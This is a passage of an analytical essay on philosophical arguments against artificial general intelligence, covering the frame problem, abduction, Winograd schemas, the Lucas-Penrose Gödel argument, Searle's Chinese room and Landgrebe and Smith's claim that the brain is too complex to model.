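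A robot gains nothing by ignoring a fact if it has to examine the fact first. In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) describes the wide frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system without magic can be sensitive to what is relevant in a context. Even when a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, which effects are relevant depends on its task. A robot making tea can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard can now wipe the shelf.

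Some researchers reply that people overlook things too, so a machine needs only decent shortcuts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor answers that a shortcut has to draw a boundary around what to consider, and the original question was where to draw it. He is right that the reply doesn't explain where the boundary should go. But it makes the engineer's task easier, because someone might find a good boundary by trial and error without a theory of why it is good.

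Dennett himself didn't think the frame problem showed that AI was hopeless. People make midnight snacks without considering whether mayonnaise dissolves knives, so he reasoned that there must be some way to ignore what is irrelevant. He thought AI deserved credit for discovering that this ability needs explaining. He also noticed that researchers had set learning aside and tried to install everything an adult knows, which he wrote might be "a dangerous short cut".

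### Fodor's central systems

Fodor thought the frame problem set a limit on what psychology could explain. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he distinguished between modules and central systems. A module deals with one kind of input and has no access to most of what the person knows. For example, two lines of equal length look unequal when one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails, even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor placed the modules at the fairly low level of perception and language, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*.

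Central systems decide what to believe, and they can use anything the person knows, including facts with no obvious connection to the question. For example, somebody who hears about a storm may decide not to drink the milk, because they know that storms can cut off the power and that refrigerators need it. No one could list in advance every fact that might bear on that decision. Fodor compared this to science, where evidence for a theory can come from any field. He concluded, in what he called his First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science, that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. This law is the psychologist's version of the prediction that AI will stay domain-specific, because it implies that researchers will make progress on the specialized parts of the mind and make none on the general part.

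Fodor returned to the subject in 2000 with *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*. A critique, *Yes, it does*, separates two problems in the book, relevance and what Fodor called global properties. Simplicity is a global property. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. On the standard computational theory of mind, a mental process handles a thought according to the thought's own form, much as a computer handles a string of symbols. The thought about the wind has the same form in both cases, so its form alone cannot determine which plan it complicates.

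Ludwig and Schneider (2008) argue in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* that Fodor's argument defeats itself if it is about what is possible in principle. A simpler problem is that a program can take the whole plan as its input, just as a word processor can count the words in a document even though no single word shows how long the document is. Fodor responded that the "whole plan" may turn out to be everything a person believes, which is far too much to go through for every decision. That may be true, but it is an objection about time, and a faster or cleverer method could overcome it.

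Other philosophers, including Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers, hold that the mind consists entirely of modules, with no central systems. Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* tries to answer Fodor within that framework. Fodor objected that something must decide which module gets which problem, and that this decision requires the general judgment the modules were supposed to replace. The same objection applies to attempts to build AGI by connecting many narrow systems.

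In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker replies that Fodor's criticisms apply to a mind built like a Turing machine, the simple imaginary computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Pinker never claimed that the mind was built that way. He also thinks Fodor set the standard for human thought too high by modeling it on science, which is the work of many people over centuries, while a person deciding about the milk considers only a few things.

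### Guessing at explanations

Much of what Fodor's central systems do is what the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, inferring an explanation from what one observes. Larson makes abduction the center of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who knows that rain wets streets, and that it has rained, can deduce that the street is wet. Someone who has seen a wet street after every shower can conclude by induction that rain wets streets. Someone who sees a wet street and guesses that it has rained is using abduction. The guess could be wrong, since a burst pipe would also explain the water, and no rule of logic produces the list of possible explanations.

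Larson argues that understanding ordinary events and conversations takes constant abduction, which neither deduction nor induction can replace, and that nobody has a theory of abduction that a programmer could use. Older AI systems relied on deduction and machine learning relies on induction, so he sees no path from either approach to general intelligence.

Larson is right that abduction is a different form of inference, but a system trained by induction may still be able to perform it, because the way a system learns need not resemble what it can do afterwards. If a programmer gives a current language model code that crashes, the model will suggest a cause, run a test, and suggest another cause if the test fails, which is abduction in Peirce's sense. Larson could say that the model is choosing among explanations that people have already written down. But mechanics and doctors mostly do that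 too, and his argument would then cover only explanations that are new to everybody, a much smaller part of intelligence than he had in mind.

### Problems beyond human understanding

Chomsky argues that some explanations may be permanently out of reach. He distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which human minds are not equipped to solve. A rat can learn many mazes, but it will never learn one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction, because it cannot form the idea of a prime number. Human minds are biological too, so Chomsky expects them to have limits as well. One of his candidates for a mystery is how people choose what to say. Their remarks suit the situation, but the situation doesn't determine them.

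The philosopher Colin McGinn made a similar case about consciousness in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He holds that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people cannot grasp it. They can learn about their experiences only through introspection and about the brain only through observation, and neither method gives them a concept that would connect the two.

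Human understanding quite plausibly has limits, but it is hard to know which questions lie beyond them, because an unsolvable problem looks much like one that nobody has solved yet. McGinn's argument has little bearing on what machines will be able to do, because it is about experience, not ability. He also holds that ordinary biological processes give every human brain the property that nobody can understand. If those processes can produce it without anyone understanding it, an engineer might be able to do the same.

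Chomsky's example is more relevant here, since choosing what to say is an ability. Language models now routinely produce remarks that are new and suitable. In a 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, he and two co-authors complained that such models explain nothing about human language. They may well be right, but that would mean engineers have built a machine that can use language without explaining how people do it.

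### Building without explaining

The main reply to all these arguments is that people can build something without being able to explain how it works. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of it. People took aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain.

Evolution produced intelligence without first explaining it, so an explanation is not strictly necessary. This is weaker evidence that engineers could do the same, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals.

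Neural networks are better evidence, because their makers wrote the training procedure but no one can tell from the billions of numbers it produces why a model picked one word over another. Researchers have worked out what some parts of some networks do, mostly after the networks were working. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two schools that had competed since the early days of AI, one that modeled intelligence as problem solving and used logic, and another that modeled it as learning and used statistics. The arguments about rules apply mainly to the school that used logic.

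Dreyfus supplied a good part of this reply. In 1992 he discussed NETtalk, a network that learned from examples to read English text aloud intelligibly. Researchers trained it several times from different random starting points, but they found no consistent set of features across the trained versions and nothing that looked like a theory of pronunciation. Dreyfus took this as a sign that a system can be skilled in a domain without having a theory of it. That supports his view of human skill, but it also removes the reason to think engineers need a theory before they can build a skilled machine.

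Dreyfus thought that the network approach was getting "its deserved chance to fail", and he still expected it to fail because networks would not generalize as people do. His example was an army network that was supposed to spot tanks among trees. The photos with tanks were taken on a sunny day, so the network learned to detect shadows instead. This was a valid generalization from the photos, but not the one the army wanted. The story may be a legend, since nobody has traced the original experiment. Dreyfus suggested that a network might need the brain's size, architecture and initial connections before its judgments of similarity matched ours.

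Language models lack the brain's architecture and initial connections, but they group things similarly enough to us for ordinary conversation. This is probably because they learn from text, in which people have already recorded the distinctions they care about. A library contains many hints that tanks matter more than shadows, which a few hundred photos of a forest don't provide.

### Testing common sense

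In 2012 the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of whether machines have the common sense that Dreyfus and Fodor considered so hard to capture. Its questions are called Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had used one in his early work on language. A typical schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The machine has to say what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about putting objects into containers. The designers tried to avoid sentences that a program could solve by checking which words often appear together.

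At a contest in 2016, the best program scored 58%, when guessing would have scored about 50%. By 2019, language models with some extra training scored around 90%, close to human level, although nobody had written them any rules about everyday objects such as suitcases.

Critics soon found problems with the test. Paul Trichelair and colleagues reported that 37 of the 273 standard schemas contained clues of the kind the designers had tried to avoid. In a sentence about a race car overtaking a school bus, the word "fast" gives away the answer. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) gave credit only for solving both versions of a schema, and removed other sources of unearned credit, the models of the time did little better than chance without extra training. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems filtered to remove easy clues. Their best model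 scored 79%, compared with 94% for people, though by 2023 GPT-4 had reached 87.5%. In 2022, Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus were among those who declared the original challenge defeated and concluded that it had been a poorer test of common sense than its designers had hoped.

The objections show that the 2019 scores overstated what the models could do. They don't restore the claim that machines cannot handle such sentences until someone explains how people do it, because current models also handle newly written ones, and a handful of shortcuts would not get a model through a long conversation. But a schema is an easy case of the frame problem, because the machine gets the one sentence that matters and two possible answers, whereas R1 had to think of the bomb without being asked about it.

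### Relevance in a trained network

For each word in a text, a language model calculates how much weight to give every earlier word, and it repeats this in each of its many layers. Training determines how it assigns the weights. A text of 1,000 words has about half a million pairs of words to weigh, which a modern chip can process in a fraction of a second. Dennett's third robot instead went through facts one at a time and decided which to ignore. Because the model weighs every pair, anything in the text can affect how it treats anything else, which is what Fodor said a central system must allow. What the model learned in training is spread through its numbers, so it doesn't have to search a list of facts about storms and milk.

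In 2000 Fodor counted AI's failure to reproduce everyday common sense as evidence for his view, but that evidence has mostly gone. Dreyfus's claim that AI had stagnated is also mostly out of date. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of lecture slides on Dreyfus's report, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks already outperformed people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus had seen stagnation. The exception was problem solving, and models have improved a great deal at that since then. Dreyfus was right, however, that writing down facts and rules was a poor way to build these abilities.

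The philosophical question is still open because nobody can explain in general terms how a trained network gives weight to the right things, and sometimes it fails to. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added one irrelevant clause to school math problems, such as a remark that some of the kiwis were smaller than average, and the accuracy of the language models they tested fell by as much as 65%. Those models are old now, and irrelevant details mislead people too. But an engineer who cannot explain how a model picks out what matters cannot predict when it will pick the wrong thing, and has to find out by testing it.

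## The arguments from Gödel's theorem and the Chinese room

If engineers can build things they cannot explain, Dreyfus and Fodor have shown much less than they hoped. Two other arguments would apply however engineers build AI, because they are based on what a computer is. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that no computer can know all the mathematics that a person can. The philosopher John Searle argues that no computer understands anything merely because it runs a program. Neural networks also run on digital computers, so these arguments would apply to them as much as to programs of handwritten rules.

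### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions (axioms) and rules of inference, stated so exactly that a computer could check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem, which states that for any consistent formal system strong enough to do simple arithmetic, there is a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove.

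Call the system F. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turns claims about what F can prove into claims about whole numbers. He then constructed an arithmetical statement, G(F), that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence." Logicians call it F's Gödel sentence. If F proved G(F), a proof would exist, and F, which can check proofs, could prove that it exists. F would then prove both G(F) and its negation, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), and G(F) is true because this is what it states.

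This reasoning can be formalized within F, so F can prove "If F is consistent, then G(F) is true." If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which is impossible if F is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second theorem, and most of the problems with Lucas's argument come from it.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, thought the first theorem proved that minds are not machines. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a definite stock of built-in assumptions and types of operation. With enough paper, somebody could write these down as axioms and rules. The statements the machine can produce as true would then be the ones that the corresponding formal system can prove. From there the argument runs as follows, in the first person:

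1. Suppose my mathematical ability is formal system F, so that F proves exactly what I could come to know about arithmetic.
2. My reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G(F).
4. But I can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
5. So I can know something that F cannot prove, and I am not F.
6. I could do the same with any other formal system, so I am not a machine.

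A critic could add G(F) to the machine's axioms, but the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever has one it cannot prove, because a finite rule generates the additions and Gödel's method applies to the whole system. Lucas compared the debate to a game in which his opponent names a machine and Lucas points to something it cannot do.

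Lucas wanted only to show that minds and machines are different, and it didn't matter to him which was better. He allowed that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and he admitted that the question they fail on is rather trivial, but he thought one failure was enough to show the difference.

### Turing's answer

The mathematician Alan Turing had answered this kind of argument eleven years earlier, using a related result of his own about questions that a given machine must get wrong or never answer (Turing 1950). One such question is whether another machine, described in a way that relates it to the first, will ever answer "yes" to anything. Turing replied that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people give too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased when a machine gives one. He also pointed out that a person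 who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines, since another may get that question right.

Lucas had a fair answer to the last point. If a person is a machine, they are one particular machine, so he only had to show that they differ from each machine. But he still needed a reason to think that people don't have limits of the same kind. Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, thought the proof looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His counterexample, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. If he is consistent, the sentence is true and the rest of us can say so, but nobody would conclude from this that we have a kind of mind that he lacks.

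### Where the argument breaks

The mistake is in step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that too. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, asks what we should expect if human reasoning were a sound formal system, meaning one that proves only truths. We should expect people to see the conditional but be unable to establish that F is consistent, which is the position people are in, as far as anyone can tell.

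In a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995) argues that we could know our own reasoning is consistent without knowing that F is consistent, even if our reasoning is F, as Lucas supposes. The first is an ordinary claim about mathematicians' methods, while the second is a hugely complicated mathematical statement about one particular formal system. A program that simulates a mathematician's brain might be as long as the New York telephone book. The mathematician could trust their own reasoning completely and still be unable to tell from the listing whether the program proves only truths, and they might not even recognize the program as themselves.

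Paul Benacerraf had made a similar point in 1967, suggesting that people might be machines too complicated for people to understand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas replied that computers and other mathematicians could help him find the Gödel sentence of a complicated system. Writing the sentence down is mechanical, but Lucas would still need to know that the system was consistent, and his helpers would have the same difficulty.

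Lucas also argued that a mind can step outside a formal system and give informal reasons for trusting it. Mathematicians do this, but a machine might do it as well. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) points out that mathematicians both choose their assumptions and prove things from them. Gödel's theorem limits the proving. Choosing assumptions is fallible and follows no exact calculus, and the paper finds no reason why a machine could not do it.

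Another reply is to deny that people are consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence, so the theorem sets no limit on it. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that our contradictions are mistakes, and that we withdraw one of the conflicting claims when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent system would assert anything. This describes people well, but a program can also withdraw its mistakes, and Putnam observed that Gödel's theorem does not cover programs that do. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) has since extended incompleteness to systems that revise their output and eventually settle, so revision alone does not free a machine from such limits, though it doesn't follow that people are free of them.

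Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, for people as well as machines. Lucas believed, perhaps correctly, that Gödel rejected the second option, but Gödel's theorem doesn't rule it out.

### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His first conclusion was that human mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure) that they can know to be sound. Chalmers thinks this is correct but harmless, because people may still use an algorithm whose soundness they cannot know.

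In his reply to critics, Penrose (1996) accepts that it is logically possible that mathematicians are blindly following some unfathomable rule, but he finds this far-fetched because they believe that they understand what they are doing. He also does not see how natural selection could have produced an algorithm good enough for advanced set theory, since our remote ancestors had no use for it.

Neither reason is very strong. Every step of a proof can be clear even if the brain process that found the steps is not. And evolution might have favored a general ability to reason, which people much later applied to sets. Penrose more or less agrees, since he thinks evolution favored "understanding". He adds that understanding is not computation, but that is the claim he set out to prove.

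Penrose's second argument is cleverer because the mathematician doesn't have to inspect F. Suppose that I am F. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, the system consisting of F plus the premise "I am F". It follows that G(F′) is true. F′ should prove everything I can work out from the supposition that I am F, including G(F′). But by Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′). This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

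Chalmers, who credits Daryl McCullough with the idea, replies that the contradiction would arise even if nobody were a computer. Any reasoner who can do arithmetic, can think about their own beliefs and is certain of being consistent will reach a contradiction when they consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." They can see that believing it would make them inconsistent. Since they are certain they are consistent, they conclude that they don't believe it. But that is what the sentence claims, so they now believe it and have contradicted themselves. The contradiction depends on the reasoner's certainty about their own consistency, which Penrose's argument also assumes.

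Penrose answers that the problem disappears if the reasoner only asserts that particular computations will never stop, because the paradoxical sentence is not a statement of that kind. He describes an imaginary system that asserts all the true statements of this kind and no false ones, and that can trust itself without contradiction. But this system is non-computable by design, so it shows that such a reasoner is conceivable without showing that mathematicians are like it. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* also reports that several authors, particularly Koellner, think Penrose's argument has logical problems that probably can't be resolved, even if people are sound.

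We must give up either certainty or the idea that the brain computes, and giving up certainty is a much smaller concession. Mathematicians can rely on their methods without a guarantee that the methods are perfect, and their history suggests that they should not expect one. Competent people accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose says that such errors are correctable and that he is concerned with what mathematicians could see in principle. Putnam objects that this changes the subject from actual mathematicians to an ideal one. An ideal mathematician might be able to do what no computer can, even if every actual mathematician's brain could run as a program. Penrose admits that this is conceivable, but asks how mere computers could strive toward a non-computable ideal.

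### Penrose's physics of mind

Penrose thinks that minds have a physical explanation. He reasons that if brains do something no computer can simulate, physics must contain a process that no computer can simulate, and he looks for it in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, which collapses to one state when somebody measures it. Penrose thinks that superpositions also collapse by themselves, for reasons connected with gravity, and that no computer could calculate which state results. He and Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The outcome might then change the strength of connections among thousands of neurons at once. Penrose acknowledges that the physical theory needed to describe this does not exist yet.

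The main physical objection is that superpositions are fragile and the brain is poorly suited to sustaining them. Stanley Klein pointed out that the brain is warm and made of floppy proteins that can vibrate in an enormous number of ways. He also asked how a quantum state could pass from one neuron to the next. Penrose conceded both difficulties and called the second a fundamental problem for the proposal.

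Even if Penrose were right, engineers might learn to build devices that use the physics he attributes to the brain. His argument would then rule out general intelligence on ordinary computers, but not in all machines. Lucas also thought that a sufficiently complex artifact might begin to have a mind of its own, though he would no longer have called it a machine.

### Why AI proofs do not settle it

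AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Lucas and Penrose could accept every one of those proofs. Lucas granted that a machine could reproduce any particular piece of intelligent behavior and denied only that one machine could reproduce all of it. He compared this to the fact that every number has a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others. If a computer can check an AI's proof, the proof belongs to some formal system, and the theorem is not one of the truths that system cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose's claim is about everything a mind could ever come to know, so no finite list of results can test it.

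This protects the argument from refutation but makes it nearly useless for predicting what AI will do. A single machine could prove every theorem that people ever prove, and do all their other work too, without contradicting Lucas. It would be sure to miss only a truth about its own formal system, and nobody has shown that people do better with theirs. AGI on any of the usual definitions has to match actual people, who only ever do a finite amount of mathematics.

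Penrose did make one prediction that could be proved wrong. *Shadows of the Mind* contains a dialogue with an imaginary robot mathematician, and in 1996 he wrote that he certainly did not believe a computer-controlled robot could converse so easily and intelligently. Language models now hold conversations like that, about mathematics and much else, so he was wrong. He also expected that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a computer without real understanding, but he set no deadline for this.

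### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) accepted AI as a tool for studying the mind but argued against what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people can tell that he didn't. Programs like Schank's could give the same answer by using stored information about restaurants.

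Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book that tells him which symbols to hand back when he receives others. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, though he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

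The most common objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that if he memorized the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's answer doesn't settle the question, because something can be true of a process in a person's head without being true of the person. If he memorized a complete program for a fluent Chinese speaker, he would be running a process that could discuss its tastes and its opinion of the hamburger story in Chinese, while he knew nothing about either. Asking him in English whether he understands would be a poor way to find out whether the process does. He replies that his critics' only reason to credit this second system with understanding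 is that it gives the right answers, and that whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He's right about that, but he has no independent test either, apart from how absurd the idea seems to him.

The idea that the whole room understands Chinese may seem absurd partly because the story hides how much work the person would have to do. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word. At one per second, a person working by hand would take more than 6,000 years. Nobody has reliable intuitions about whether a process like that understands anything.

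According to the robot reply, the program lacks understanding because it has no contact with the world, but a robot with a camera and limbs would understand. Searle thinks this concedes that shuffling symbols is not enough for understanding. He adds that he could sit inside the robot without knowing that some of the Chinese symbols he received came from its camera, or that some of those he sent out moved its arms. This answer works if the robot reply is that the man inside would understand, but if the reply is that the robot would, the answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply.

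Others proposed a program that simulates the firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answers by imagining the man operating a system of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse, a junction between neurons. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and the Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the program copies only the pattern of firings and not the brain's power to produce understanding.

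Later in the paper, Searle points out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he sees no reason to think that a simulation of understanding really understands anything. The comparison works for consciousness if consciousness, like rain, depends on what a thing is made of. It works badly for ability, because a computer that simulates a chess player makes real moves and can beat a real opponent.

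### Why the Chinese room limits nothing a machine can do

Even if Searle is right, his argument gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any task or to stay within one domain. Searle assumes that the man in the room answers every question as well as a native speaker. He also says that a system could duplicate a native speaker's abilities and still not understand Chinese. A machine could therefore meet all the usual definitions of AGI, which are about ability, and Searle could still say that it understood nothing.

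Searle denies that a program could be enough by itself for understanding, but he doesn't claim that artificial understanding is impossible. He thinks brains are machines that understand, and that an artifact with the same causal powers would understand too, perhaps even one made of quite different materials.

Searle's thought experiment assumes a machine that always behaves as if it understands, so it doesn't support the prediction that AI will break down on anything unfamiliar because it lacks real understanding. Skeptics sometimes use it that way, but the prediction fits Penrose's view that a machine without understanding will eventually reveal this in its behavior.

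## The argument that the brain is too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith base their argument on the nature of the brain, whereas Lucas, Penrose and Searle based theirs on the nature of computers. As strict materialists, Landgrebe and Smith think the brain obeys the ordinary laws of physics. But they also think that nobody will ever model its behavior mathematically, and that a computer can run only what somebody has modeled mathematically. They conclude that no engineer will ever build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow.

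### From complex systems to the impossibility of AGI

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith give the argument roughly as follows:

1. An AGI must have intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer such a thing is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
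4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith count a trained neural network as a mathematical model too. It is in effect one very long equation with numbers that come from data. In the second edition of their book (2025), they keep the core argument and add a chapter on the limits of physics.

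They use "impossible" to mean mathematically impossible, not just impossible with today's technology. One of their examples of a merely technical impossibility was a controlled fusion reaction that releases more energy than it takes in. Within months of publication, a laboratory in California achieved one, counting only the laser energy that reached the target. A mathematical impossibility would be permanent, and the standard example is the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

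Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behavior people can predict with equations. A nuclear reactor is a logic system while it works properly and a complex one when it gets out of control. They list seven properties of complex systems:

- *Change:* parts come and go, and new kinds of part can appear.
- *Varied interactions:* what one part does to another depends on what kind of part each is, and a part's role can change.
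- *Overlapping forces:* several basic physical forces act at once.
- *Non-ergodicity:* averages over many cases can mislead about a single case.
- *Drivenness:* energy from outside keeps the system from settling down.
- *Dependence on context:* the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps moving.
- *Chaos:* tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

They say that even one of these properties makes a system complex. By that standard, three bodies moving under one another's gravity form a complex system, because their motion can be chaotic. But Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, points out that NASA has still landed a spacecraft on an asteroid and brought samples back to Earth. He therefore takes the argument to apply to systems with all seven properties, such as living things.

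Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, also points out that Landgrebe and Smith in places describe complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable predictions. If that is the definition, premise 4 is automatically true, and they need to prove that the brain is a complex system.

An earlier version of the argument was about conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that an AGI would have to reproduce how people behave in dialogue, and that no program can do this because there can be no mathematical model of that behavior. In the 2022 book they added that developers could not collect enough data to train a network that responds appropriately to any conversation as a whole. They expected conversation machines to miss puns and to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question.

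Current language models usually handle both. Landgrebe and Smith reply that chatbots merely react to input and cannot keep up a conversation that meets anyone's deeper psychological needs. This claim is much narrower than their original one. Their general argument applies to everything a brain does, though, so it doesn't depend on this claim.

### A bet that pays on average and ruins most players

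In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith restated the argument with non-ergodicity at its center. A process is ergodic if the average over time along one history equals the average over all possible histories. For a quantity $X$ that changes with time $t$, this means

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X].$$

The left side is the average of $X$ along a single history, over a longer and longer time $T$. The right side, $E[X]$, is the average over all histories. The two are roughly equal for water at rest in a bottle. Over a long enough time, one molecule spends equal time in equally sized parts of the bottle, so following it would give the same picture as a snapshot of all the molecules. This no longer holds if somebody heats or shakes the bottle.

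Their example of a non-ergodic process is a bet described by Ole Peters. In each round a fair coin multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, so average wealth over all players grows by 5% a round. But each player lives through only one history, in which the multipliers apply one after another. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That works out at √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the player loses about 5% a round. For players who start with $100, the two averages soon separate:

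| Rounds | Average wealth over all players | Wealth of a player who wins half the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds only about one player in seven has more than the original $100. A few enormous fortunes produce the high average.

Something can therefore be true of a large collection of cases but false of nearly every one of them, and a model that has learned only averages may predict badly. But the bet is very easy to model. A few lines of arithmetic show what happens to a typical player, and a program that watched a few hundred rounds could estimate the odds and both multipliers. Landgrebe and Smith accept that real complex systems lack the regular patterns that make the bet easy to model. If so, it is the lack of these patterns that would defeat a model, and a non-ergodic process can still have them.

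### From the bet to machine learning

A network trained on photos of cats and dogs from one suburb may do poorly on photos from elsewhere. Landgrebe and Smith claim that any machine that has to deal with the human world is always in this position, because human behavior and its surroundings will keep producing things outside the sample, however much data developers collect.

Saba (2022), in a review that shares the title *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, illustrates this with driverless cars. However much traffic a company records, once many cars drive themselves, their collective behavior may change how traffic works and make the recordings out of date.

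One weakness here is that a non-ergodic process need not involve distribution shift. Suppose a mint makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. Somebody picks a coin and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the tosses will average either 90% or 10% heads, while the average over all the coins is 50%. But a program trained on many coins from the mint would do well with a new one, since it could tell which kind it had after a few tosses. Language models do something similar when they adjust to what a user said earlier in a conversation.

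The larger weakness is concluding that a model will fail because nothing guarantees it will work. Distribution shifts usually leave much unchanged. Traffic full of driverless cars still has lanes, brakes and pedestrians, and developers can keep recording it and retraining their systems. How well a model performs after a shift depends on how much of what it learned still applies, which has to be tested because statistical learning theory doesn't determine it in advance.

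### Two theorems that seem to favor AGI

Some defenders of AGI answer Landgrebe and Smith with a result about neural networks, the universal approximation theorem. Suppose $f$ is any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is any margin of error, however small. Then a network $g$ with a single hidden layer exists that stays within the margin for every input $x$ in that range:

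$$|f(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon.$$

Some argue that if intelligent behavior is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, a large enough network can reproduce it.

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers to the argument from the universal approximation theorem. The theorem establishes that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It covers only a fixed range of inputs, while the world keeps producing new kinds. It also assumes a stable function to approximate, and they deny that one exists for human behavior. The first answer is enough to defeat the argument. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range, and nobody takes that as a reason to expect AGI from them. The better evidence for neural networks is what they have learned to do in practice.

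A deeper reply comes from physics. The original Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, a simple idealized computer, can compute anything a person could compute by following exact instructions. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a version about physical systems, now often called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The computer has to be a quantum computer because physical systems obey quantum mechanics. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, but it may take impractically long. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is right, a computer could simulate it.

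Landgrebe and Smith first object, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture and not a theorem. Their main objection is that a simulation needs the right equations and an exact description of the brain's starting state. A brain contains roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Nobody has an exact description of its state or any way to measure it. They conclude that a simulation may be possible in principle, but that we can never obtain the models it needs.

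This answer weakens their argument considerably, because they now say outright that they do not consider a complex system's behavior uncomputable once somebody knows the equations and the starting state. Their claim is then that people cannot discover the equations and measure the starting state. That may be right, but it is a different kind of impossibility from the halting problem, which would remain unsolvable even if we knew every detail of every program.

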